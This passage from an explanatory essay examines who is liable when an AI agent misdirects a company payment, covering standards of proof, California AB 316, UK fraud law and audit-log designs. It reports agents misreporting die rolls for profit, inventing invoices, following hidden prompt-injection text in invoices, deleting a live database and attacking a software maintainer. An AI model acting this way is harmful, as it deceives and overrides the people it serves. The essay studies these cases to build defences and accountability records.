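The researchers also tried six ways of warning the models against dishonesty. The most effective was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well. A company can't write a separate ban for every fraud an employee might hint at, so it should not rely on its agents to refuse.

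The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer agents may refuse more or less often. OpenAI's recent tests of unauthorised transactions measured what agents did without being asked, so they don't show how often newer agents refuse. An investigator can get a more relevant refusal rate by giving the employee's own words to the agent that acted again.

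The honesty figures need the same caution, because participants could gain only a few cents at a time and nobody risked prison. Nearly everyone who uses an agent at work gives it goals, so the 85 per cent rate of cheating among participants who set a goal doesn't mean that a clerk who did the same is probably a thief.

### When "maximise profit" is an order

In the die task, the only way to increase profit was to misreport the rolls. Someone who understood the task and turned the dial to "maximize profit" was therefore asking the machine to lie. A business can increase its profit in many honest ways, so the same words from a shop manager would usually be an ordinary instruction.

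It helps to ask what the request could have achieved if the agent had acted honestly. Suppose a sales manager's bonus depends on reaching £2 million in revenue by midnight. At 9 p.m. the total is £1.9 million, and the manager tells an agent to "get us over the line". The agent issues invoices for orders that no customer has placed. If £150,000 of real orders were waiting to be invoiced, the manager had an honest reason to give the instruction. But if the manager knew there were none, the instruction makes little sense except as a request for false invoices.

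The manager's past experience with the agent matters too. The first time the agent invents an order, the manager may not have expected it. But if it did so the previous quarter, and the manager noticed, took the bonus and used the same words again, the manager knew the agent was likely to do it again. A replay could show that those words lead to false invoices in 60 out of 100 runs, but this counts against the manager only if they had some way of knowing it, such as an earlier incident or a trial run.

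Managers who add "I don't need the details" come closer to wilful blindness. People often say this, usually just because they are busy, but it becomes evidence of guilt if the manager already thought the agent would probably invent orders and said it to avoid finding out. Investigators could check whether the manager usually asks for a list of new invoices but told the agent not to send it that evening.

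## Who answers for the harm when the cause cannot be settled?

An investigation can end without establishing whether the employee or the AI agent was responsible. The supplier still wants its £84,000, the clerk still denies everything, and somebody has to bear the loss. Who bears it depends largely on who has to prove their case and how strong the evidence must be.

### Three standards for one payment

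A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. A civil claimant only has to show that its account is more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities). An employer needs even less proof to dismiss someone. The *Burchell* test depends on what the employer reasonably believed, so a British employer can pass it even if the employee later turns out to be innocent. In most American states, an employer can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

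In the earlier example of a clerk whose relative openly supplied the company, the evidence supported a probability of at most about 79 per cent that the clerk had directed the agent. Jurors who accepted that figure should acquit, since it leaves at least one chance in five that the clerk is innocent. A civil court that accepted it would order the clerk to repay the money. The employer could also dismiss the clerk if it had made proper enquiries and listened to the clerk's explanation.

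If 100 clerks each faced evidence of that strength, about 79 would be guilty and 21 innocent. If every court applied its standard correctly, criminal courts would acquit all 100, including the 79 thieves, and civil courts would make all 100 pay, so 21 innocent people would each owe £84,000. Criminal courts are usually said to require stronger evidence because prison is much worse than a debt. But a dismissal for theft can end a career in accounts, and it requires less evidence than a criminal conviction or a civil judgment.

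An employer that can't prove a clerk stole may discipline the clerk for carelessness instead. That can be fair if the settings file shows that the clerk turned off the approval step. But if half the department had turned it off and only this clerk loses a job, the company is really punishing the suspected theft.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. This usually helps the defendant, but lawmakers can limit what a defendant may argue.

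### What California's AB 316 rules out

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Subsection (c) lets the defendant raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was at fault.

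According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), two opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, warned that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The Senate clarified the bill in September 2025 to preserve other defences and evidence of other people's fault. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that a plaintiff who alleges negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the damage. TechNet therefore went too far when it said that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

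The defendant loses one argument, that the AI's own decision was an independent cause that broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. In the Assembly's example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software, and a car using it accelerates into a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving that the testing was poor, even if the software made the decision to accelerate.

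The Assembly's analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive", and the Senate's staff knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. They cite a failed attempt in Canada. According to a news report they quote, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a bereavement fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

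If the clerk worked in California and the employer sued for theft, the employer would have to prove that the clerk directed the payment. A clerk who answers "I gave no such instruction" is denying that claim, not admitting a wrong and blaming the AI's autonomy. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) interprets the law as allowing defendants to show that their actions did not cause the harm. The law's wording is still awkward for an innocent clerk, because "the agent did it by itself" may be the whole truth but is very close to the defense the law forbids.

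If the employer sued for carelessness instead, the clerk could not avoid liability by saying that the agent picked the account. The clerk could still argue that nobody in the department would have foreseen such a mistake, or that the employer was mostly at fault for letting an agent edit bank details at all. The section restricts only defendants, so a clerk who sues over the dismissal can blame the agent.

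The supplier is in a stronger position. A company that pays the wrong person generally still owes the right one, so the supplier may not need to prove that anybody was at fault. If the supplier also claims for further harm, such as a contract it lost because it was short of cash, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. The company "used" the agent, on any ordinary reading, by giving it to its accounts staff. Employers also often have to pay for their employees' wrongs, so blaming the clerk may not help the company.

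A defendant who proves that a stranger hid text in the invoice is making a different argument, that a person used the AI to cause the harm. Subsection (c) allows evidence of that person's fault. That evidence may not clear the defendant, though, because prompt injection is a well-known risk. A company that let its agent change bank details based on emailed invoices would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The Assembly's analysis says that other parties' fault would reduce the damages in proportion. For purely financial losses, however, California generally lets a claimant collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, so the company could have to pay the share of a fraudster nobody can find.

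AB 316 does not govern criminal cases. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes the law as a limit on "civil defendants". A clerk on trial for theft can still tell the jury that the agent acted alone, and the prosecution has to disprove that beyond reasonable doubt.

### When the employer pays for the employee

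Under vicarious liability (*respondeat superior*), an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can use similar rules to attribute an AI's conduct to people and companies without treating the AI as a legal person. They note that the law of agency routinely binds people to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. Such rules would suit the supplier, who could claim from the company without finding out whether the clerk or the agent caused the harm. They are less useful in a dispute between the clerk and the company, since each can say that the agent was working for the other.

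An employer may not be vicariously liable when an employee acts out of spite. Haynes Boone's *Revenge of the Seething Auditor* (2020) describes how Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, posted the payroll data of around 100,000 colleagues on a file-sharing website. Some of them sued Morrisons. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously found for the company because publishing the data was not part of Skelton's "field of activities". XpertHR's *Supreme Court* explains that the court distinguished furthering the employer's business from pursuing "a personal vendetta".

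If an employee told an agent to publish the payroll out of revenge, a British employer could probably rely on that ruling. This would be much harder if the agent had published it by mistake while preparing a report. A company facing claims from its own staff would therefore be better off if the employee was malicious. The clerk's case falls between the two, because paying suppliers was the clerk's job and stealing from the company was not.

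### The British offence of failing to prevent fraud

Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation commits an offence, punishable by a fine, if an employee or someone else who performs services for it commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The directors need not have known about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

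According to the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the prosecution must prove the employee's fraud to the criminal standard, even if nobody prosecutes the employee. For the same offence, the company has to prove its procedures only on the balance of probabilities.

The company would not normally be guilty over the missing £84,000, because a clerk who steals from it intends a personal benefit and the company is the victim. It is more likely to be guilty in the case of the sales manager whose agent issued false invoices to reach a bonus target. The Home Office gives the similar example of a salesperson who mis-sells to earn commission. An intention to benefit the company can be inferred because the salesperson gains only if the company does.

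But the prosecution must first prove that the manager committed fraud. If the jury thinks the agent may have invented the orders on its own, the case against the company fails too. A language model is not an employee and presumably can't commit the fraud itself. A company accused of this offence therefore has reason to blame a software error, whereas a company in Morrisons' position would prefer to blame a malicious employee.

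Blaming the AI is a weaker excuse when a person has read the false statement. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical finance director who approves an AI-written market announcement that the company has won a profitable contract. The director knows that nobody has signed the contract yet, and assumes the company could later blame a system failure. The law firm thinks it would be largely irrelevant that the AI introduced the error, because investigators would focus on what the director knew when approving the text. They would also ask for the director's prompts, so the company's own records could provide evidence of dishonesty.

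The offence came into force on 1 September 2025, and prosecutors had not used it in any publicised case in its first year, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026). Wider rules for attributing the crimes of senior individuals to their companies took effect on 29 June 2026, and they don't require prosecutors to show that anyone meant to benefit the company. These rules could apply to the finance director but are very unlikely to apply to a clerk.

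The United States has made the criminal misuse of AI a priority without changing who answers for it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise existing laws, including those on computer crime and wire fraud. The direction covers people who use AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who use it during such access to further another crime. It mentions "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully. The order creates no offence and no presumption about who directed an agent. It might well cover an employee who had an agent wipe the company's servers, but it does not obviously cover a clerk who misdirected a payment through a system they were allowed to use.

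### Make the user explain

Existing law only partly settles who should be responsible when the cause of a loss is unclear. One answer is to hold the agent's user responsible unless they show another cause. Users know what they asked for, choose when to run the agent and can often watch it work. If users never had to answer for unexplained losses, a dishonest user would have a reason to word requests vaguely and keep no records. This rule would give that user a reason to keep good records. The sponsors of AB 316 made a related argument, that people who profit from AI shouldn't escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their own machines.

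But the sponsors had technology companies in mind, and a clerk on a salary may have had no choice about using the agent. The clerk could show another cause only with records that the employer holds, which is why the sub-postmasters lost. The rule would also catch many innocent people. In the replay example, with starting odds of 1 to 200, only about 16 in 100 wrong payments came from a secret order. If none of the clerks behind those 100 payments could prove a model error, the rule would catch about 84 innocent people along with the 16 thieves.

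The rule makes more sense for someone like the operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. The operator chose the agent, ran it anonymously, and released only some of the messages despite having all of them.

### Protect the employee when records are missing

The opposite rule would stop a company from dismissing or suing an employee for a deliberate act unless it produced records good enough to test the employee's story. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the danger this rule is meant to prevent. When an automated system fails, a person who had limited control over it may take the blame. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

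One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to blaming them while overlooking the designers and managers who had set the conditions they worked in.

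The clerk could easily end up in the operators' position. The company chose the agent, its permissions and what to log, but only the clerk's name appears beside the payment. Only the company could have paid for better records before anything went wrong.

However, Elish's concept describes people who had little control, and a clerk who planted the false account number had a lot of control, so the comparison can't show that this clerk is innocent. A thief could also exploit the rule by logging in with an API key, which keeps some sessions out of the company's central transcripts, and then citing the missing transcripts as a defense. The rule would need an exception for employees who deliberately keep sessions out of the transcripts or destroy the records.

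Even with that exception, some thieves would keep their jobs because an administrator forgot to switch on a setting. The company could limit the danger by moving the clerk to work that doesn't involve payments, on full pay and without accusing anyone. It might also respond to the rule by recording everything its staff do, which would be unpleasant for the people the rule is meant to protect.

### Charge whoever could have prevented it

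A third approach places the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it, whether or not the clerk was honest. For the £84,000, that is probably the company. Someone there could have rung the supplier on its old number before the agent changed the bank details. The call would have taken a few minutes and would have stopped the payment whether the cause was a dishonest clerk, a forged invoice, hidden text or an error by the agent. The supplier could not have prevented the loss because it did not know that a payment was about to go astray. This approach also gives companies a reason to make such calls.

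Placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply is harder when several parties could have done so. In the PocketOS case, the company had let an agent work on live systems, and Railway's system deleted the database without asking for confirmation. Each could argue that the other's precaution would have been cheaper. Almost any loss also looks preventable afterwards, so a court would have to ask what a sensible company would have done without knowing that this loss would happen. And because the approach decides only who pays, a thief may still be working in the accounts department, or an innocent clerk may still be under suspicion.

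The three rules conflict less if each applies only to the decision it suits. The third is the best way to decide who pays the supplier, because the supplier should not have to wait for a verdict on the clerk. The second, with its exception, is the fairest basis for dismissing the clerk or demanding the money back. The first is reasonable for people who choose their own agents and hold the only records. None of them justifies lowering the criminal standard of proof, even though some guilty employees will go free.

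### When the company investigates itself

All three rules depend on evidence that the employer often controls, because it holds the logs, chooses the investigator and decides what to ask. Like Morrisons, the employer may also have its own interest in what the investigator finds.

People who control the facts can shape early accounts of an accident. At Three Mile Island, according to Elish, plant managers and the nuclear regulator hid the extent of the damage from the public in the first days and weeks. Reporters relied on press releases from the managers, the regulator and the governor's office, and their coverage focused on the operators' mistakes.

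An outside investigator helps, but the company still pays the investigator and supplies the files. When OpenAI let METR's researchers examine the Hugging Face attack, they worked on OpenAI's premises and investigated questions agreed with OpenAI. An accused clerk needs more than the investigator's report, so the company should give the clerk, or an expert acting for the clerk, the same copy of the records that the investigator received. It should also list any records it never kept or has lost, so that nobody mistakes a missing log for proof that nothing happened.

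A court can put some pressure on a company that withholds evidence. If the company let logs expire after it knew of the dispute, a civil judge may infer that the logs would have damaged its case. A British tribunal may find that an employer that never looked at the transcript did not investigate reasonably. But these remedies come after the clerk has lost the job, and only if the clerk can afford to bring a claim.

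A California bill, SB 7, would have protected employees at an earlier stage by prohibiting employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline them, O'Melveny reports. Governor Newsom called the bill's restrictions overly broad and vetoed it in the same month that he signed AB 316. SB 7 might have stopped a company from dismissing the clerk solely because its software's analysis of the logs attributed the act to a human.

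## What would have to be recorded in advance to settle the question?

The best time for a company to decide what to record is before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows which records will help it. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone has specified the policy it concerns, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "The AI agent did it" includes none of these details. A claim such as "Nobody told the agent to change this supplier's bank details in March" is easier to check because a company can work out which records would support or contradict it.

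### An identity for the agent

If the agent has its own identity, a log can separate its work from the clerk's. The usual tool is a token, a small signed file that a program presents to another system to prove what it is allowed to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. The supplier database could then record that the accounts agent changed the bank details on the clerk's behalf. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that letting the agent use the clerk's login undermines non-repudiation, the ability to stop people from later denying what they did.

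*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user and one identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. For example, a clerk might sign a token that lets the agent read this week's invoices and pay suppliers at their existing accounts until six o'clock. The supplier database could then reject a change of bank details without knowing why the agent attempted it. The paper advises companies to enforce such limits with ordinary software, because a model can misread a limit written in plain English or be misled by hidden text.

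This record helps rule out the possibility that the clerk typed in the new number by hand or that a colleague's agent entered it. It is less reliable when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard ready for everyday use lets every system in such a chain trace the authority back to a person.

Official standards are at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft by Booth and colleagues drew over 600 formal responses. In late 2026 the project's web page at the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still gave its status as "soliciting comments". The page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), had a summary of the responses but not the practice guide that the project is meant to produce.

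The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working draft called AIMS on how agents should prove their identity and authority. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of things to log includes the action an agent requested but omits details such as the recipient. A company that logged only the minimum would know that the agent had asked to change a supplier's record, but not which account number it had entered.

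### What the model had read

For each consequential act, such as a payment or a deletion, the company would save everything needed to replay it later: the full context, with every document in its original form, the list of available tools, and the exact model version and settings. If the saved context contains no hidden text and no note about the supplier, the investigator can rule out both as causes and focus on the clerk's messages and a possible model error.

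Vendors withdraw old models, so the company could also ask for a contract that gives it access to them for as long as it keeps the logs.

The saved context would be much easier to interpret if every piece of text had a label showing its source. The software around the model would attach the label when the text arrived, for example "typed by the clerk in the chat at 16:02" or "extracted from invoice 7, received by email at 09:14". An investigator could then see whether an instruction to change the account came from the clerk, a colleague's shared file or an invoice. The model must not write the labels, because hidden instructions could cause it to write false ones.

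Labels are hard to preserve when the agent rewrites what it has read. If it condenses the clerk's message and three invoices into one memory note, the note needs all four labels, and the investigator needs the originals to see which one supplied the account number. Booth and colleagues say their project might explore tracking the sources of prompts and other inputs. Ewing's (2026) opinion column, *How Do You Know When an AI Agent Has Gone Rogue?*, complains that current safety checks assess whether an action looks plausible but not where the instruction came from.

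Standing instructions need an edit history as well. Programmers already use software that keeps every version of a file and records who changed which line and when. If the agent's memory files could be edited only through such a system, with a personal login, the clerk could not add a note anonymously. The history would also show whether the agent had written the note itself. Ewing warns that a false memory can affect every later session, so if another clerk's agent paid the wrong account after the date of the edit, that clerk may have been a victim of the same note.

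An edit history still can't tell a thief from a clerk who copied the number from a fraudster's letter.

### Approvals that name the act

Zhao illustrates the value of a good approval with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each attachment and its recipient before the agent sends it outside the firm. A separate server records the approvals, and the mail system records the deliveries. For one email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail system logged delivery of the same file to the same address four seconds later. The agent's log matched both records, so records from three systems supported the finding that the email met the policy.

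Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat window, but the server had no record of approval. Zhao concludes that this email broke the policy, but notes that the user may still have meant to send it. The AIMS draft similarly states that chat confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The server's record helps an investigator because the agent can't write it.

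A digital signature ties an approval to one exact act. The clerk's phone or security key holds a secret number and uses it to compute a signature from the text on the screen. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the account number has changed. The agent must not have access to the secret number, or it could approve its own requests.

Payment companies are building something similar for shoppers. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several schemes, including one from OpenAI and Stripe that standardises checkout by agents and one from Visa that lets a shop confirm which agent it is dealing with. Google's scheme, AP2, does the most to record what the buyer wanted. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a buyer who is present sees the final purchase and signs a "mandate" for it. Otherwise, the buyer signs a mandate that sets limits in advance, and the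 agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The companies handling the sale then check the purchase against the buyer's limits and return signed receipts.

AP2 requires the approval screen to run on ordinary software without a language model, so a misdirected agent can't change what the buyer sees once it has drafted the mandate. But if hidden text has caused the agent to put a fraudster's account in the draft, the buyer has to notice the wrong number on the screen. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates and receipts, which matters if a dispute begins months later. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that makes each mandate work only once, because an agent might otherwise reuse one when several requests run at the same time.

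A company paying invoices also has to know whether the clerk was allowed to approve an £84,000 payment. *Provable Authority* proposes checking each request against the company's register of who may authorise what, including spending limits, and then issuing a permission that can be used only once.

A valid signature on the new account number would largely rule out the claim that the agent changed the account without the clerk's knowledge. The clerk could still have been careless or believed a fraudster. If there is no signature, the payment system should block the payment, and if the payment goes through anyway, the company is also at fault.

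### A log that reveals tampering

All these records are worth little if the clerk, the agent or a manager can quietly rewrite them. A tamper-evident log makes changes visible by using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and altering one letter gives a quite different one. Each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it, as in this example with invented four-character hashes (real ones usually have 64):

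| Entry | Text | Hash of the entry before | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:02 Clerk asks agent to change the supplier's account to one ending 4471 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 16:03 Agent changes the account | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 16:05 Agent pays £84,000 | b93a | 2f60 |

Suppose the clerk later changes entry 1 to "Clerk asks agent to clear the week's invoices". The hash of entry 1 becomes d405, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who checks the log will find the mismatch. If the clerk replaces 7c1e with d405, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one in entry 3.

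Someone with full control of the log could recompute all three entries and make the chain consistent again. But the final hash would no longer be 2f60, so anyone else who had kept a copy of the original hash could detect the forgery. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that reports the first break in the chain and supplies the latest hash for storage elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that only an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own log.

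That matters to the clerk because the employer may also want to change the record. The company could send the latest hash every hour to its auditor and to a staff representative. They could learn almost nothing about a log entry's contents from a hash of the whole entry, but neither side could rewrite anything older than an hour without detection.

Hashes cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote. If the clerk's request had never reached the log, entry 2 would have come first and every check would have passed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a recorder of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its aims. Hashes also cannot detect an entry that was already false when the software wrote it.

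Zhao proposes finding missing entries by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write and in which every relevant action must appear. If the bank made 61 payments and the log contains 60, one is missing. This works well for payments and emails, but less well for instructions, which may not pass through any second system.

A log can also lose entries without anyone deleting them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. An employer that treated every gap as a deletion by an employee would accuse innocent people, so it should first test how many records the log loses under a normal workload.

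### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. Only certain biometric systems must log specified details, such as who checked the results. The article doesn't require any system to record whose instruction led to an act or where a text came from.

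The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for the system's provider. Six months would have been long enough in the case of the missing £84,000, which was discovered within weeks.

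These duties are not yet in force. The amending regulation of July 2026 delays them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by Annex I, such as machinery with its own safety rules. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

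The clerk's agent may never be covered, because Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring but does not appear to list paying invoices. It does list AI that monitors and evaluates staff. If the company used AI to search the agents' logs for dishonest clerks, that software could be high-risk even if the agent is not. In that case, Article 26 would require the company to tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

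### Should the agent query or report an instruction?

The clerk gives the agent its tasks, but the company supplies the agent and wants it to serve the company. The clerk's request alone is therefore not a good reason for the agent to help steal from the company. The agent could ask for confirmation, refuse, or report the instruction to somebody else.

Asking will usually be best when an instruction is unusual but could be honest. South and colleagues suggest that software should ask the user "or another authority" to confirm borderline or risky actions. The agent might point out that the new account differs from the one the company has used for three years, and ask whether anyone has rung the supplier on its old number. An honest clerk might then call and discover the fraud. If a dishonest clerk falsely answers yes, that answer is much better evidence than a click on "approve", because it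 is a specific statement that phone records or the supplier can contradict.

Asking the clerk about a change of bank details won't stop a clerk who is determined to steal, so a second person should also review the change. That person should see the clerk's request and the document containing the new number. The agent's summary isn't enough, because any text that misled the agent may also have shaped the summary.

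The agent should refuse any act the company has banned outright, such as paying an account that nobody has verified, and it can do so without judging the clerk's motives. Refusing on suspicion is harder to defend, because honest requests can look strange and the clerk may then make the payment by hand, leaving fewer records. A refusal does leave a trace of what the clerk tried next. An honest clerk might attach the supplier's letter and ask again. It looks much more suspicious if the clerk removes every mention of a new account before asking again, although people also shorten requests when software seems to have trouble processing them.

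Reporting a clerk is more serious, because even a fairly accurate agent would report many innocent people. In the earlier example, 100 of 20,100 sessions contained a secret order to steal. Suppose the agent reports 90 of those 100 and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the other 20,000. The company would receive 290 reports, and 200 of them (69 per cent) would be about innocent clerks. A fraudster could cause more false reports by hiding text in an invoice to make an ordinary request look like theft.

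A report should therefore describe the transaction without judging the clerk. A reviewer can check the statement "The new account number came from an invoice that arrived today and differs from the stored number", whereas "The clerk appears to be stealing" is only a model's guess. The report should go to a small team outside the clerk's line of management, since the manager may have given the order, and the clerk should be able to read it and reply. The agent shouldn't contact the police or the supplier by itself, because a misleading invoice could fool it.

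### Privacy, cost and habit

Saving everything an agent reads means saving much of what employees write. A clerk may mention an illness when asking the agent to rearrange a meeting, or ask it for legal advice after being accused of something. An innocent clerk has good reason to want a full record of a disputed payment, but that doesn't justify the employer reading everything else the clerk wrote.

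The company can reduce the intrusion by saving the full context only at consequential acts and by encrypting it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its log by default and lets someone reveal one event without opening the rest. Opening a record could require two people, one chosen by the staff, and the log could record each opening. The accused clerk should have the same right as the employer to ask for a record to be opened. The context for a payment may still include everything the clerk wrote earlier in the session, which is intrusive, but starting a new session for payments would help.

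Logs also collect bank details, customers' names and passwords. In *aiAuthZ*, the company can erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents rather than the encrypted contents themselves. After erasure, the log still shows that the agent changed a record, but the text that might explain why is gone. A company should therefore suspend erasure as soon as a dispute begins.

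Fingerprints can leak information too. A computer can quickly hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers and see which one matches, so the software should mix in some random text before hashing a short item.

Storage is a weaker objection. If a company's agents carry out 100,000 consequential acts a year, and the context for each is a megabyte of text, about as much as a long novel, the records take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Scanned documents take more space, but the company has to keep its invoices anyway. Searching gets slower as a log grows, but *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports times of 0.16 and 0.68 seconds for two kinds of search at 50,000 lines, which is fast enough for an investigation. Setting the system up and paying people to maintain it will probably cost more than storage.

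NIST compares approval by habit to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person accepts one. The remedy is to ask for fewer signatures. The clerk could sign once for a batch of payments to existing accounts, within a limit, and sign separately only when an account changes. If accounts change twice a month, the clerk has a fair chance of noticing each change.

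Spoken instructions are the hardest to record. If a manager tells the clerk over lunch to use a new account, the clerk's name will be on the request and the signature. The signing screen could include a field for who requested the change and send that person a message, so that a manager who gave the order has to confirm or deny it while people still remember the conversation. But no company system will record a clerk's private agreement with a friend who has opened a bank account.

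### The £84,000 with these records in place

Suppose the company had all these records when the clerk asked the agent to clear the week's invoices, and that its payment system required a signature for any new account number. The signature request would show the old and new numbers together, and the clerk would have no way to switch it off. In several versions of the story the clerk would probably have noticed the change and the money would have stayed where it was. If the clerk signed anyway, this is roughly what an investigator would find:

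| What happened | What the records show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk planted a false note | The clerk's login added the note on Monday, and the clerk signed the change on Tuesday | Whether the clerk knew the number was false |
| The clerk was careless | A broad request, a forged invoice with no hidden instruction, and a signature after two seconds | Whether the company had trained the clerk to check |
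| Hidden text misled the agent | The number and the instruction to use it both have the invoice's label | Who wrote the invoice |
| The agent confused two suppliers | The number has the other supplier's label, and replays on the same model sometimes repeat the mistake | Why the clerk didn't notice |

The clerk in the first row can no longer say that the agent invented the number or changed the account in secret. The remaining defence is that somebody deceived the clerk in a particular letter or phone call on Monday. There should be a copy of any letter that came through the company's post or email, and the phone company may have a record of a call. A clerk who can point to neither isn't necessarily lying, since fraudsters also ring people's private phones, but the investigator knows which day to ask about.

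The third row still covers both a clerk whom a stranger attacked and a clerk who sent in the hidden text from an anonymous address. To tell these cases apart, the investigator would need evidence from outside the company, such as the bank's record of who opened the new account.
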